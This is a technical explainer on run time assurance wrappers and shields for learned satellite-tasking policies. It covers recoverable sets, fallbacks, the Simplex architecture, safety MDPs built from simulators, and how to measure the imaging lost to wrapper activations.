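# Run time assurance for learned spacecraft controllers: verified fallbacks and what their activations cost in imaging

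## How a run time assurance wrapper works on a satellite

Run time assurance (RTA) is a method for using a controller that nobody has proved safe. While the system runs, separate software checks each of the controller's commands and overrides any that would break a safety limit. In their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call the unproven part the primary controller. It is there for performance and may be a human pilot, elaborate conventional software or a neural network. The wrapper around it consists of a monitor, override logic and a fallback, which is a simpler, more trusted way of running the system until the danger has passed.

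On a satellite that photographs the Earth, the primary controller may be a network that decides every few minutes which target to photograph next or whether to charge the battery instead. A run of bad decisions can end the mission. The wrapper prevents this by switching to a fallback controller, but the camera usually stops while the fallback is in charge, so the satellite takes fewer images.

### The satellite and its limits

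An agile Earth-observing satellite can turn its whole body to aim the camera ahead of, behind or to either side of its path. Customers request images of targets on the ground. Each target stays within reach for a few minutes on a pass, and the satellite slews (turns) from one to the next. Operators have usually planned the sequence in advance. In *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, Stephenson, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub contrast this with choosing requests on board during flight, which can take advantage of unforeseen opportunities and leaves operators less to do.

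Solar panels charge the battery only when they are in sunlight and roughly facing the Sun. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and may spend more than 30 of them in eclipse (the Earth's shadow), running on its battery. Pointing the camera at a target generally leaves the panels at a worse angle to the Sun.

A satellite turns using reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels inside its body. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the body turns in the other. Thin air and the pressure of sunlight constantly exert small torques on the satellite, and the wheels absorb these by spinning faster. A wheel at top speed can absorb no more, and the satellite may lose control of its pointing. Slowing the wheels, known as desaturation or momentum dumping, requires thrusters or magnetic torquers, which are coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field.

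Images are useful only once they reach the ground. The satellite stores them and sends them down when it passes over a ground station. This downlink takes power and often requires a particular orientation. So most of the satellite's tasks compete over which way its body points.

Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, simplify satellite tasking to a choice among four modes: charging, momentum dumping and two kinds of imaging. In their example, an image counts only if the pointing error is below 0.008 radians, about half a degree, and the body is turning at less than 0.002 radians per second. For safety, stored charge must never fall below 20%, and wheel speed must never exceed 80% of its maximum.

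### Where the policy comes from, and why tests do not certify it

Reinforcement learning produces the controller by trial and error in a simulator. The controller is a policy, a function that takes in what the satellite observes and returns an action. In Reed and colleagues' work, the observation consists of position, velocity, pointing error, turning rate, wheel speeds, stored charge, and two indicators for whether the Sun and a target are accessible. After each action, the simulator computes what happens, and a formula called the reward scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's network to make actions with good consequences more likely. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) describes a simple example, a policy for a CubeSat (a small satellite built from ten-centimetre cubes). The reward was the fraction of the simulated episode during which the satellite stayed operational,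 and an empty battery or a saturated wheel counted as unrecoverable failure.

The finished network is often small. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, give two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes as typical, after training on thousands to millions of simulations. The network is also usually frozen, so the same observation always yields the same action. It is still hard to test, because the satellite can get into so many different situations and a fatal one might be very rare. A thousand test runs without a failure only show, at 95% confidence, that the policy fails in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000, and only for the kinds of run that the testers drew from their simulator. The strictest standard in commercial aviation concerns events with a probability of one in a billion.

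Policies for agile imaging satellites often perform poorly when the mission is longer than the training episodes or the conditions differ from those in training. *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Earth-Observing Spacecraft Using Training Environment Enhancements* addresses this weakness by varying the training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 application papers and found that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation. They also point out that penalising unsafe behaviour in the reward can encourage a policy to respect a limit but does not enforce it.

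One could try to prove that the network itself is safe. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe such a proof in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, for a network that docks one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The proof shows that the spacecraft would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region, and never at an unsafe speed. They present this as the state of the art and also as a sign of its limits, since the method works only with few observations, few actions and fairly simple dynamics.

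Engineers verify the wrapper rather than the learned policy, so they can retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof. The 2022 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists this as one of the main advantages of RTA, but also warns that engineers still need some confidence in the controller inside the wrapper.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the satellite has just finished taking an image. Its software uses sensor readings to estimate its current position, orientation, wheel speeds and battery charge. Both the policy and the wrapper may depend on these estimates, so a faulty battery gauge can cause both to fail at once. Designers therefore add checks on the inputs, for instance that readings keep arriving and fall within a reasonable range.

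The policy proposes a command, such as a slew to a new target followed by an exposure. Before executing the command, the wrapper runs it through a model of the satellite to predict the state at the end of the action. The model must include the power budget and the torques on the wheels, but it can leave out much else, including the value of the picture.

Next comes the check. The monitor tests whether the fallback, starting from the predicted state, could still keep every safety limit. The states for which it could make up the recoverable set. If the predicted state is in that set, the command passes through unchanged. If not, the wrapper applies the fallback, such as turning the panels to the Sun. Write *x* for the current state, *a* for the proposed action, F(*x*, *a*) for the predicted next state, *b* for the fallback action and R for the recoverable set. The switching rule is then:

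apply *a* if F(*x*, *a*) ∈ R; otherwise apply *b*.

The rule protects the satellite whatever the policy proposes, provided the satellite starts in R. If the command passes, the monitor has checked that the next state is in R. If the command fails, the fallback acts, and the next state is still in R because R contains exactly the states from which the fallback can continue safely. The satellite is therefore in R at every later decision. This argument assumes that the model is right and that no limit is broken during an action, between one check and the next. Verifying a real wrapper largely consists of showing that these assumptions hold.

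When a satellite chooses among a handful of actions, researchers often call the wrapper a shield. *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, a software example from the AVS Lab spacecraft research group, shows two ways to use one. With action replacement, the shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy chooses it, while action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

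An unlatched wrapper returns control to the learned controller as soon as the check passes again. A latched one keeps the fallback running until a separate release condition holds, for example that the battery has reached some higher level or that someone on the ground has looked into the problem. The unlatched wrapper leaves more time for imaging, but it can switch back and forth between the controllers when the satellite is near the check's boundary, and each round trip could mean a slew towards the Sun and another away from it.

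### Why "safe now" is not enough

The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states that currently satisfy the limits. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car breaks no limit because it has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the brakes can slow the car by one unit of speed per unit of time, then the highest recoverable speed at distance *d* from the wall is √(2*d*).

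Much the same reasoning applies to a battery, with an eclipse in place of the wall. In this example with invented numbers, a satellite circles the Earth every 95 minutes, with 60 minutes in sunlight and 35 in shadow. It draws 60 W in shadow, so an eclipse uses 35 Wh. The battery must never hold less than 20 Wh, so the satellite must enter the shadow with at least 55 Wh.

With its panels on the Sun it gains a net 40 W, which is 10 Wh in a quarter of an hour. Fifteen minutes before the shadow, then, it needs 45 Wh, provided that it does nothing but charge from then on. With *t* minutes of sunlight left the threshold is

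55 − (40/60) × *t* watt-hours, and never less than 20.

A satellite with 30 Wh at the fifteen-minute mark is well above its 20 Wh limit but can no longer avoid falling below it. Even with constant charging, it would enter the shadow with 40 Wh and have 5 Wh left at sunrise.

In this example, each image takes three minutes, including the slew, and the battery level holds steady during that time instead of rising because the panels get less light. Five targets, A to E, come into reach one after another in the last fifteen minutes of sunlight. The satellite has 46 Wh stored, and the policy proposes to photograph all five.

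| Minutes to shadow | Battery | Proposed image | Predicted battery after the image | Threshold at that time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46 Wh | A | 46 Wh | 47 Wh | lost, charge instead |
| 12 | 48 Wh | B | 48 Wh | 49 Wh | lost, charge instead |
| 9 | 50 Wh | C | 50 Wh | 51 Wh | lost, charge instead |
| 6 | 52 Wh | D | 52 Wh | 53 Wh | lost, charge instead |
| 3 | 54 Wh | E | 54 Wh | 55 Wh | lost, charge instead |

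All five images are lost, and the satellite enters the shadow with 56 Wh. A few minutes of charging don't make room for even one image, because the threshold rises exactly as fast as the battery fills and the margin stays at 1 Wh. Taking an image would reduce that margin by 2 Wh, the charge that the satellite would otherwise have taken in.

If the satellite had started with 51 Wh, the margin would have been 6 Wh, and the wrapper would have allowed A, B and C, then refused D and E. The wrapper cannot save margin for E, even if E is the most valuable target. Only the policy can do that, by charging earlier or skipping A.

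The limits also interact. Turning to the Sun requires the wheels to change speed, so a satellite with an acceptable battery charge but nearly saturated wheels may be unable to carry out its fallback. A recoverable set that treats the battery and the wheels separately can wrongly include such a state.

### Choices in the design

The 45 Wh threshold is an example of an explicit monitor. Engineers work out the boundary of the recoverable set in advance, so the onboard check only compares two numbers. An implicit monitor instead simulates the fallback from the predicted state, in this case facing the Sun until the satellite enters shadow and then waiting out the eclipse. It passes the command only if the simulated battery charge never drops below 20 Wh.

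The simulation can stop early if it reaches a state that engineers already know to be safe from then on. In the example, sunrise with 20 Wh in the battery is such a state, because an hour of charging restores 40 Wh and the next eclipse uses only 35 Wh.

Explicit monitors are fast on board, but computing the boundary of the safe set becomes intractable for systems with many interacting quantities. The usual methods then produce a set well inside the true one, and the wrapper acts needlessly in every safe state they leave out. An implicit monitor avoids much of this and is easy to update, because a change in the satellite requires only new simulation parameters. But it needs more onboard computing, and its forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they run. An implicit monitor also allows the fallback itself to be unproven software, because the system keeps the last trajectory that passed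 the check and follows it if the fallback fails to produce a new one.

Designers also choose whether the wrapper intervenes by switching or filtering. Switching hands control to the fallback. Filtering changes the command only as much as safety requires, typically by solving a small optimisation problem whose constraints come from control barrier functions, which are inequalities that restrict how the system may approach a limit. Hobbs and colleagues note in their 2026 framework that filtering can respect many limits at once, while switching designs generally handle one or a few and can be more conservative. But a filter needs a command it can adjust by degrees, such as a torque. An image scheduler chooses among discrete actions, such as "charge" or "photograph target C", so its wrapper mostly switches.

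The same framework separates two sorts of fallback. A recovery fallback only deals with a particular danger, for example by charging the battery or slowing the wheels. A reversionary fallback is a simpler controller that can continue the mission, such as a set of rules or a script written by operators. During an override, an imaging satellite that falls back to a conservative timetable of images takes mediocre pictures instead of good ones, while one that falls back to Sun-pointing takes none.

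### Simplex and safe mode

Run time assurance is usually traced to the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha (2001) stated its principle in the title of a paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis written under Sha, summarises the design as a switch between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one, which gives the whole system the safety of the first and the features of the second.

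The Simplex architecture is somewhat older than the famous paper. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories and defence systems to upgrade their software without stopping it. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. With this scheme, an upgrade has no effect if only a minority of the copies receive it, but if a majority do, a bug in it can bring down the system. Simplex runs the new code while keeping the old code ready to take over.

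Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified checker confirms that its output is in order and contains the original items. The slow program takes over whenever the fast one is late or wrong. Steering a machine is harder because it may be impossible to tell in advance whether a command is correct. Sha therefore proposes judging a command by the state it leads to. If that state is still within the stability margin of the simple controller, the command gets "the benefit of doubt".

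This is already the switching rule, and Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real case. The 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

Simplex is still in use. Adhikary and Dey (2026) apply it to AI-enabled controllers in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*. They criticize existing methods for designing the backup because these ignore the deadline by which it must correct the system's course, a serious omission for a satellite approaching an eclipse.

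Spacecraft have long had something similar in safe mode. When a fault occurs, the satellite stops its work, turns its panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground. Writing about their research programme at the US Air Force, Hobbs and colleagues call safe mode a "rudimentary form of RTA". It is a switching design with a recovery fallback, but it generally responds to a fault that has already happened, whereas a wrapper tests a command before carrying it out. Safe mode also in effect stops the mission, while an ordinary charging override might last fifteen minutes. Much of the effort in spacecraft RTA goes into interventions that keep the satellite safe while it continues its mission.

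### Counting activations and their cost

An activation is one occasion on which the wrapper replaces or changes the policy's command. The activation rate is the number of activations divided by the number of decisions or checks. It means little without the denominator, because the same satellite behavior can produce very different rates. In the eclipse example, the wrapper overrode all five decisions in the last quarter of an hour, a rate of 100%. If those were the only overrides in the sunlit hour, the rate over its twenty decisions was 25%. A monitor that checked once a minute, day and night, would have logged 15 overrides in 95 checks, or 16%. The 2022 tutorial instead counts the seconds or time steps for which the recovery is in control, which gives a long override more weight than a short one.

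Counting activations also doesn't separate the necessary ones from the needless ones. The clearest work on this comes from aviation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter is an RTA system with a human pilot as the primary controller. In May 2016 it pulled a student pilot's aircraft out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, after the force of a turn had made the pilot unconscious. To define a nuisance activation, the system's designers asked pilots in a 1995 study to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they must. From the results, they decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

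False alarms reduce the number of images a satellite takes. If the threshold at the fifteen-minute mark were 60 Wh instead of 45, the wrapper would refuse images that the satellite had more than enough energy to take. Reed and colleagues report that spacecraft shields commonly have this fault, as they tend to be overly conservative and interrupt tasks too often.

The effect on imaging has three components, and it is best to keep them apart.

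The most visible effect of an override is the loss of images while it lasts. In the example, the satellite loses five images because the policy would otherwise have photographed all of targets A to E. If clouds had covered two of those targets, it would have lost only three useful images, with the same five activations. An override over open ocean, with no targets in reach, loses no images.

The satellite can also lose images after an override ends, while it slews back toward its targets. If a charging override ends in the middle of the sunlit hour with the next target 70 degrees from where the camera is pointing, the turn takes 140 seconds at half a degree per second. The satellite misses any target that passes out of reach in that time. The policy is back in control by then, so a log of activations does not show what caused the loss. The eclipse example happens to avoid this loss because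 the satellite has 35 minutes of darkness in which to turn around.

Both losses have to be weighed against the images gained because the satellite survives. Without a wrapper, the satellite in the example takes its five pictures, enters the shadow with 46 Wh and comes out with 11 Wh, well under the limit. If the policy then spends half of the next sunlit hour charging and half taking ten more images, the battery holds 31 Wh at the start of the next shadow and runs flat four minutes before sunrise. This ends the mission with a total of fifteen images.

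The wrapped satellite has no images at the start of that hour. Each orbit it can collect 40 Wh and needs 35 Wh for the eclipse, which leaves 5 Wh for imaging, enough for five images every two orbits. It catches up with the unwrapped one after six orbits, about nine and a half hours, and stays ahead from then on. A three-orbit test would have ended while it was still behind, making the wrapper look like a poor choice.

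A wrapper gains more images when the policy it protects is worse. In simulations for *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024), an imaging satellite without a shield failed in every run well before the ten-orbit limit, typically from loss of power. Almost any working wrapper will gain images in the long run over a policy that fails this early. A policy that already manages its battery well would survive without the wrapper, so it gains no images from having one. Any imaging time lost to overrides and slews is then a net loss, accepted in exchange for protection from failures that the tests did not include.

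## The first wrapped imaging policies, 2020 to 2023

The first researchers to wrap a learned imaging policy used a shield, a computer science method that others had already tried on robots in mazes, a simulated car and a hot water tank.

### Shielding as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) defined a shield by two properties, correctness and minimum interference. A correct shield prevents every violation of the safety rules, and a minimally interfering one blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

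Engineers compute the shield before training begins, using safety rules written in a formal language and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states that describes what can happen after each action, and it covers only what matters for safety.

In the water tank example, a learner tries to save energy by choosing when to open the inlet valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield does not need to include how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which nobody knows in advance.

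The algorithm treats safety as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step the environment makes any move that the abstraction permits, and the controller responds by opening or closing the valve. The controller loses if a rule is ever broken. The algorithm finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can keep every rule forever, whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the whole computation takes less than a second. The finished shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because opening it commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

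A shield uses the same switching rule but replaces the recoverable set with the winning region, which includes every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe. The recoverable set depends on one particular fallback, so for the same model the winning region is at least as large, and the shield may need to intervene less often.

Both of the shield's properties depend on the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever the shield blocks an action, some environment that fits the abstraction would have made that action dangerous. The real environment may be milder. If at least half a litre always flowed out of the tank each second, opening the valve at 95 litres would do no harm, but the shield would still block it. The proof of correctness requires the abstraction to include everything the real system can do. If a leak drained the tank at 3 litres a second, the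 proof would no longer apply.

Alshiekh and colleagues also discuss two ways to train the learner when the shield replaces its action. Training can penalize the proposed action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the policy may never stop proposing unsafe actions, because it has learned that they lead to good rewards. The shield can then activate often without reducing the policy's performance. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

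In all four test problems, shielded learners did better during training than unshielded ones. The simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training.

### A satellite that scans the ground below it

*Spacecraft Command and Control with Safety Guarantees using Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Harris and Schaub, 2020) applied shielding to a satellite rewarded for scanning nadir, the ground directly beneath it. According to *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites* (Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub), the satellite had to manage its battery charge and the speed of its reaction wheels. Harris and Schaub trained the policy in Basilisk, a detailed spacecraft simulator, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

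For the shield they built a safety MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a list of states and actions, together with the probability T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A safety MDP describes only the safety-relevant quantities, in coarse steps, and marks some of its states as unsafe. Harris and Schaub solved theirs with PRISM-games, a program that finds the best strategy in a probabilistic game. The principle is to work backwards. If P*ₙ*(*s*) is the best achievable probability of staying safe for *n* more decisions, then

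P*ₙ*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ T(*s′*|*s*, *a*) P*ₙ*₋₁(*s′*),

where P*ₙ* is always 0 in an unsafe state and P₀ is 1 in every other state. The maximizing action in each state is the one for the shield to impose.

Harris and Schaub trained policies with and without the shield. The shielded policies avoided unsafe states and returned to safe regions. In follow-up work in 2021, the shield also made training converge faster.

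In 2023 Herrmann and Schaub published a complete shield derived by the same method in *A comparative analysis of reinforcement learning algorithms for earth-observing satellite scheduling*. Its safety MDP has three yes-or-no quantities: whether the body is turning at 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) per second or more, whether the wheels have reached 80% of their maximum speed, and whether the battery is down to 20%.

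| Turning too fast | Wheels near top speed | Battery low | The shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none |
| yes | no | no | none |
| no | no | yes | charge |
| yes | no | yes | charge |
| yes | yes | no | charge |
| no | yes | no | desaturate |
| no | yes | yes | desaturate |
| yes | yes | yes | desaturate |

Desaturating the wheels when the battery is also low makes sense in this simulation because the satellite points its panels at the Sun while desaturating, so it can charge at the same time.

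This shield is cruder than the switching rule because it tests the current state without checking where the proposed action would lead. At 21% charge it allows any action. It also doesn't account for whether the satellite is in sunlight. The satellite's protection comes from the margin between the 20% threshold and failure, which in these simulations means an empty battery.

Whether that margin is enough depends on the satellite. The one in the earlier eclipse example draws 60 W in shadow and needs 35 Wh to get through an eclipse. Suppose it has a 100 Wh battery that falls to 20% just as an eclipse begins. The shield switches the satellite to charging mode, but there is no sunlight, and the battery is empty 20 minutes later. With a 175 Wh battery, the same 20% would just last until the eclipse ends.

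Herrmann and Schaub dealt with this by running benchmarks to make sure that no failures occurred. They describe the thresholds and actions as "hand tuned". For a second simulated satellite, which could aim at individual targets, they changed the wheel threshold to 60% and the battery threshold to 25%, and added a threshold for nearly full data storage.

Herrmann and Schaub's results also give a first indication of how much a shield reduces imaging. On the simpler problem, with 25 targets and 45 decisions, they trained some policies with ordinary PPO and others with the shield switched on. The shielded policies never broke a limit and scored close to the best plan that a slow offline search could find, but slightly below ordinary PPO. They suggest that it is harder to find a good policy that stays away from the shield's thresholds. On the harder problem, both kinds of PPO settled on mediocre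 policies. A method that used the shield's rules only to guide its search did better. It could let the battery fall below 25% as long as it did not run out, so the shield's margins may explain some of the difference. They cannot explain all of it, because PPO without a shield also did badly.

### What a hand-built model guarantees

Herrmann and Schaub wrote that their shield guarantees no resource failures. A few months later, Reed and colleagues, including Schaub, wrote that spacecraft shields were still constructed informally, which left policies with no safety guarantees. Both statements can be true only if "guarantees" in the first means just that the shield passed its tests.

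PRISM-games can calculate exactly how likely a satellite is to survive in the safety MDP, but whether the result holds for the real satellite depends on the accuracy of the transition probabilities. Suppose an engineer models the battery as fine, low or empty, and guesses that when it is low and the shield orders charging, there is a 0.1% chance that it runs out before it recovers. In the model, the satellite then has a 90% chance of surviving a hundred such episodes. If the true figure is 2%, the chance is 13%. If the engineer had entered zero, the solver would have ruled out this failure even though it can happen.

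Better estimates of the probability would only partly help, because in a model this coarse there may be no single correct value. The "low" state covers both a satellite that has just come into sunlight, which will be fine, and one that has just entered shadow, which may not be. A satellite whose greedy policy keeps taking images until an eclipse begins will more often be low at that point, so the correct probability depends on the policy. An engineer who retrains the policy therefore has to check the probability again, and avoiding such rechecks is one of the main attractions of RTA.

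The 2018 definition of a shield depends only on which transitions are possible, so the engineer has to list them all but need not estimate their probabilities. In the three-state model, however, a low battery can run out even while the satellite is trying to charge. No action is safe in the low-battery state, so the shield must stop the satellite from ever entering it, which would block a great deal of harmless imaging. The only remedy is a finer model, such as one that includes the time until the next eclipse. In 2024, Reed and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from a simulator.

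### Two sensors and a trip to the Moon

When a spacecraft scans the ground below it, each minute of scanning is about equally valuable, so an override reduces the amount of scanning roughly in proportion to how long it lasts. The timing of an override matters far more when the spacecraft images individual targets.

Nazmy and Schaub (2021), in *Autonomous Image Tasking for Surface Mapping of Large Bodies*, turned to image tasking for spacecraft that map other planets, where radio signals take too long for operators to direct every image. Their simulated satellite had two sensors and one target, Boulder, Colorado. It had to take an image at least every 6 minutes with sensor A and every 30 minutes with sensor B, and it could also point at the Sun or dump momentum. The shield again came from dividing the satellite's state coarsely at its safety bounds and solving the resulting safety MDP. The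 trained policy collected the right type of image at the right time.

Nazmy, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed this into a fuller study, *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Sensor Spacecraft Imaging*. According to Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, it treated the satellite's turning rate as a safety quantity, in addition to battery charge and wheel speed. A satellite that aims at points on the ground turns more than one that looks straight down, and if it turns too fast it may lose control of its pointing. In the shield that Herrmann and Schaub published, though, fast turning alone never causes an override. It only affects which action the shield chooses when the wheels are near their limit.

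The 2022 study also ran an Earth-trained policy in a simulated orbit around the Moon, and the shield still kept the satellite safe. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub attribute this to canonical coordinates, which measure distance in units of the central body's radius R and time in units of √(R³/μ), where μ is the gravitational constant times the body's mass. In these units, a satellite skimming the surface of any body completes an orbit in 2π, whereas in ordinary units it takes about 84 minutes at the Earth and 108 at the Moon. The policy therefore receives much the same positions and velocities as in training.

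Battery demand scales differently. For an orbit of the same scaled height, an eclipse that lasts 35 minutes at the Earth lasts about 45 minutes at the Moon, so a satellite drawing 60 W uses 45 Wh instead of 35. The wheels have less disturbance to counteract because there is no air to push on the satellite. Transition probabilities chosen for an Earth orbit are therefore wrong for a lunar one. The shield's margins were evidently wide enough in the lunar simulations, but the researchers learned this by running the simulations and could not have deduced it from the safety MDP.

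### A constellation under run time assurance

Bajenaru, Herrmann, Schaub, Ramirez and Phillips (2023) went from one satellite to several in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Control of Satellites* (conference paper AAS 23-041). In a decentralized constellation, each satellite chooses its own tasks without a central planner. Herrmann, Vaz Carneiro and Schaub do this in *Reinforcement Learning for the Multi-Satellite Earth-Observing Scheduling Problem* by training a policy on a single satellite, then running copies of it on many satellites that share a pool of targets. This keeps training simple, but the satellites have to share data on which images they have taken.

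Bajenaru and colleagues compared a learned policy with a rule-based one, both running under RTA, with up to 1,000 image requests. The study's best-known figures appear in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025), which also covers the CubeSat policy described earlier. The learned policy caused no RTA activations and imaged 34.09 targets, while the rule-based policy had an activation rate of 6.85% and imaged 33.77.

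The wrapper may have reduced the number of images by interrupting the rule-based policy. If so, and if each run contained a hundred decisions and the activation rate was measured per decision, there would be about seven activations per run and a loss of 0.32 images. Each activation would then have very little effect on imaging, with one image lost for every 21 activations.

The calculation doesn't work, because the two sides of the comparison differ in their policies as well as in their activations. To separate the two effects, one needs to know how many targets the rule-based policy would have imaged without the wrapper. The summary by Whitney and Melville gives no such number, and very different values fit the published figures equally well:

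| Rule-based policy without the wrapper (invented) | Effect of the wrapper on it | Learned policy compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 33.77 targets | none | 0.32 more |
| 36.00 targets | loses 2.23 | 1.91 fewer |
| 30.00 targets | gains 3.77 | 4.09 more |

In the middle row, activations greatly reduce imaging, and the rule-based policy performs better at imaging. In the bottom row, the rule-based policy tends to drain its satellites' batteries, and the wrapper prevents this. Differences between policies can easily be this large. Whitney and Melville also cite a study by Zeleke and Kim in which a learned scheduler handled over 85% of feasible imaging tasks and a heuristic handled only 50%.

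The gap of 0.32 targets, about 1%, may also be due to chance. Whitney and Melville do not report the number of runs or how much the results varied between them. If the count had a standard deviation of 3 targets, a gap this small would need about 675 runs of each policy to reach the usual 95% threshold. Whitney and Melville also do not say what the 6.85% is a percentage of.

A constellation's total image count can also obscure the images lost to activations. A satellite loses an image when the wrapper makes it charge while passing a target, but the constellation's total stays the same if another satellite photographs the target an hour later.

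The learned policy's 0% activation rate is easier to interpret. The wrapper never changed a command in those runs, so the policy would have imaged the same 34.09 targets without it. But safety may still have reduced the number of images, because a policy can avoid activations by charging early and skipping targets that it could safely have photographed. Activation logs don't record those missed images. A low activation rate shows that the wrapper rarely changes the policy's commands, but both may be too cautious.

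### Measuring the cost of an activation

To measure how much imaging is lost to activations, the same policy has to be run with and without the wrapper. Both runs should start from the same state, with the same targets and random disturbances. Doing this for both the learned policy and the rule-based one would give four results instead of two and fill in the missing number in the table. Pairing the runs also removes much of the noise. If the difference within a pair had a standard deviation of 1 target, 38 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 0.32 targets.

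The unwrapped satellite will sometimes fail partway through the mission, so it helps to count images both over the whole mission and only up to that failure. The whole-mission count includes the images gained because the wrapper keeps the satellite alive. The count up to the failure leaves out most of those, so it comes closer to measuring how many images are lost to the wrapper's interruptions. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub later ran this kind of comparison, using the same policy with and without the wrapper.

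Even paired runs give only an average over all the activations in a mission. A simulator could measure the effect of each activation separately. Whenever the wrapper is about to act, the experimenter copies the simulation and continues it twice, once with the override and once with the policy's own command. Comparing the two branches over the next orbit or so shows how many images the satellite lost because of that activation, including any lost while it turned back to its targets. It also shows whether the satellite would have broken a limit without the override, and so whether the activation was a nuisance. In 2023 this would have been slow, because Basilisk simulations could not be copied directly. Herrmann and Schaub had to recreate each branching point in their own search method by replaying every action from the start of the run.

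## Safety rules computed from a spacecraft simulator, 2024

Reed and colleagues, who presented their work at the American Control Conference in July 2024, used the Basilisk simulator to estimate the transition probabilities that earlier engineers had chosen by judgement. They also wrote the satellite's task and safety limits as logical formulas, from which software derives the training reward and the shield. They tested three shields with different guarantees. No shielded satellite failed, but fewer satellites finished their imaging task.

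### Task and safety as separate formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating exactly how a system behaves over time. It combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the battery is below 20%", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Four more operators deal with time: X means "at the next step", F "now or at some later step", G "at every step from now on", and U "until".

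Reed and colleagues wrote their two safety limits as a single formula. If *low* stands for a charge below 20% and *fast* for a wheel speed above 80% of the maximum, it reads:

Safety = G ¬(*low* ∨ *fast*).

The task is to take at least five images, alternating between two imaging modes and starting with mode A. Let *A* be true at any step when the satellite takes an acceptable image in mode A, which means that a target is in reach, the pointing error is small and the body is turning slowly. Let *B* be the same for mode B. Then

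Task = F(*A* ∧ X F(*B* ∧ X F(*A* ∧ X F(*B* ∧ X F *A*)))).

This requires an A image, then a B image at some later step, and so on up to five. Extra images in between are allowed.

Logicians call formulas like Task "co-safe" because a finite flight log is enough to confirm that they hold. Here, the task is complete after the fifth image, and nothing later can undo that. Formulas like Safety are called "safe" because a finite log is enough to show a violation, such as a single battery reading of 19%, though no finite log can confirm that the satellite will always respect its limits.

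The goal is a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying Task while keeping the probability of violating Safety at or below a threshold *p*. The shield depends only on the safety formula, so an engineer can give the satellite a new imaging task without computing a new shield, as long as the satellite still chooses from the same modes.

The task formula determines the reward. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a kind of checklist that records the satellite's progress, and the policy receives the current position on the checklist as part of its observation. The satellite earns a reward for each step of progress, whereas an older design rewarded it only for completing the whole list. When Reed and colleagues trained a policy with the older design, 38.9% of its runs ended in spacecraft failure, compared with 1.4% for their own version. They attributed almost all of the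 difference to how rarely the older design gave any reward.

Engineers can also add the safety formula to the reward, so that a policy that breaks a limit loses 1 point and the training episode ends. Reed and colleagues tried this without a shield on a simple problem with one orbit and one target. A policy trained on the task alone broke a limit in 27.1% of runs, and the spacecraft failed in 3.4%. With the safety formula added, these figures fell to 3.5% and zero, while task success fell only slightly, from 99.6% to 99.0%.

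### Building the safety MDP

A reward only encourages safety, so the satellite still needs a shield, which requires a model of the spacecraft. A full description may involve thousands of quantities, but Reed and colleagues kept three: how fast the body turns, how fast the wheels spin, and how much charge the battery holds.

They divided the range of each quantity into bands, and each combination of bands is one state of the safety MDP. Each safety limit has to fall on the edge of a band, so that no state contains both safe and unsafe conditions. The model had 100 states, which would result from, for example, five bands of charge, five of wheel speed and four of turning rate.

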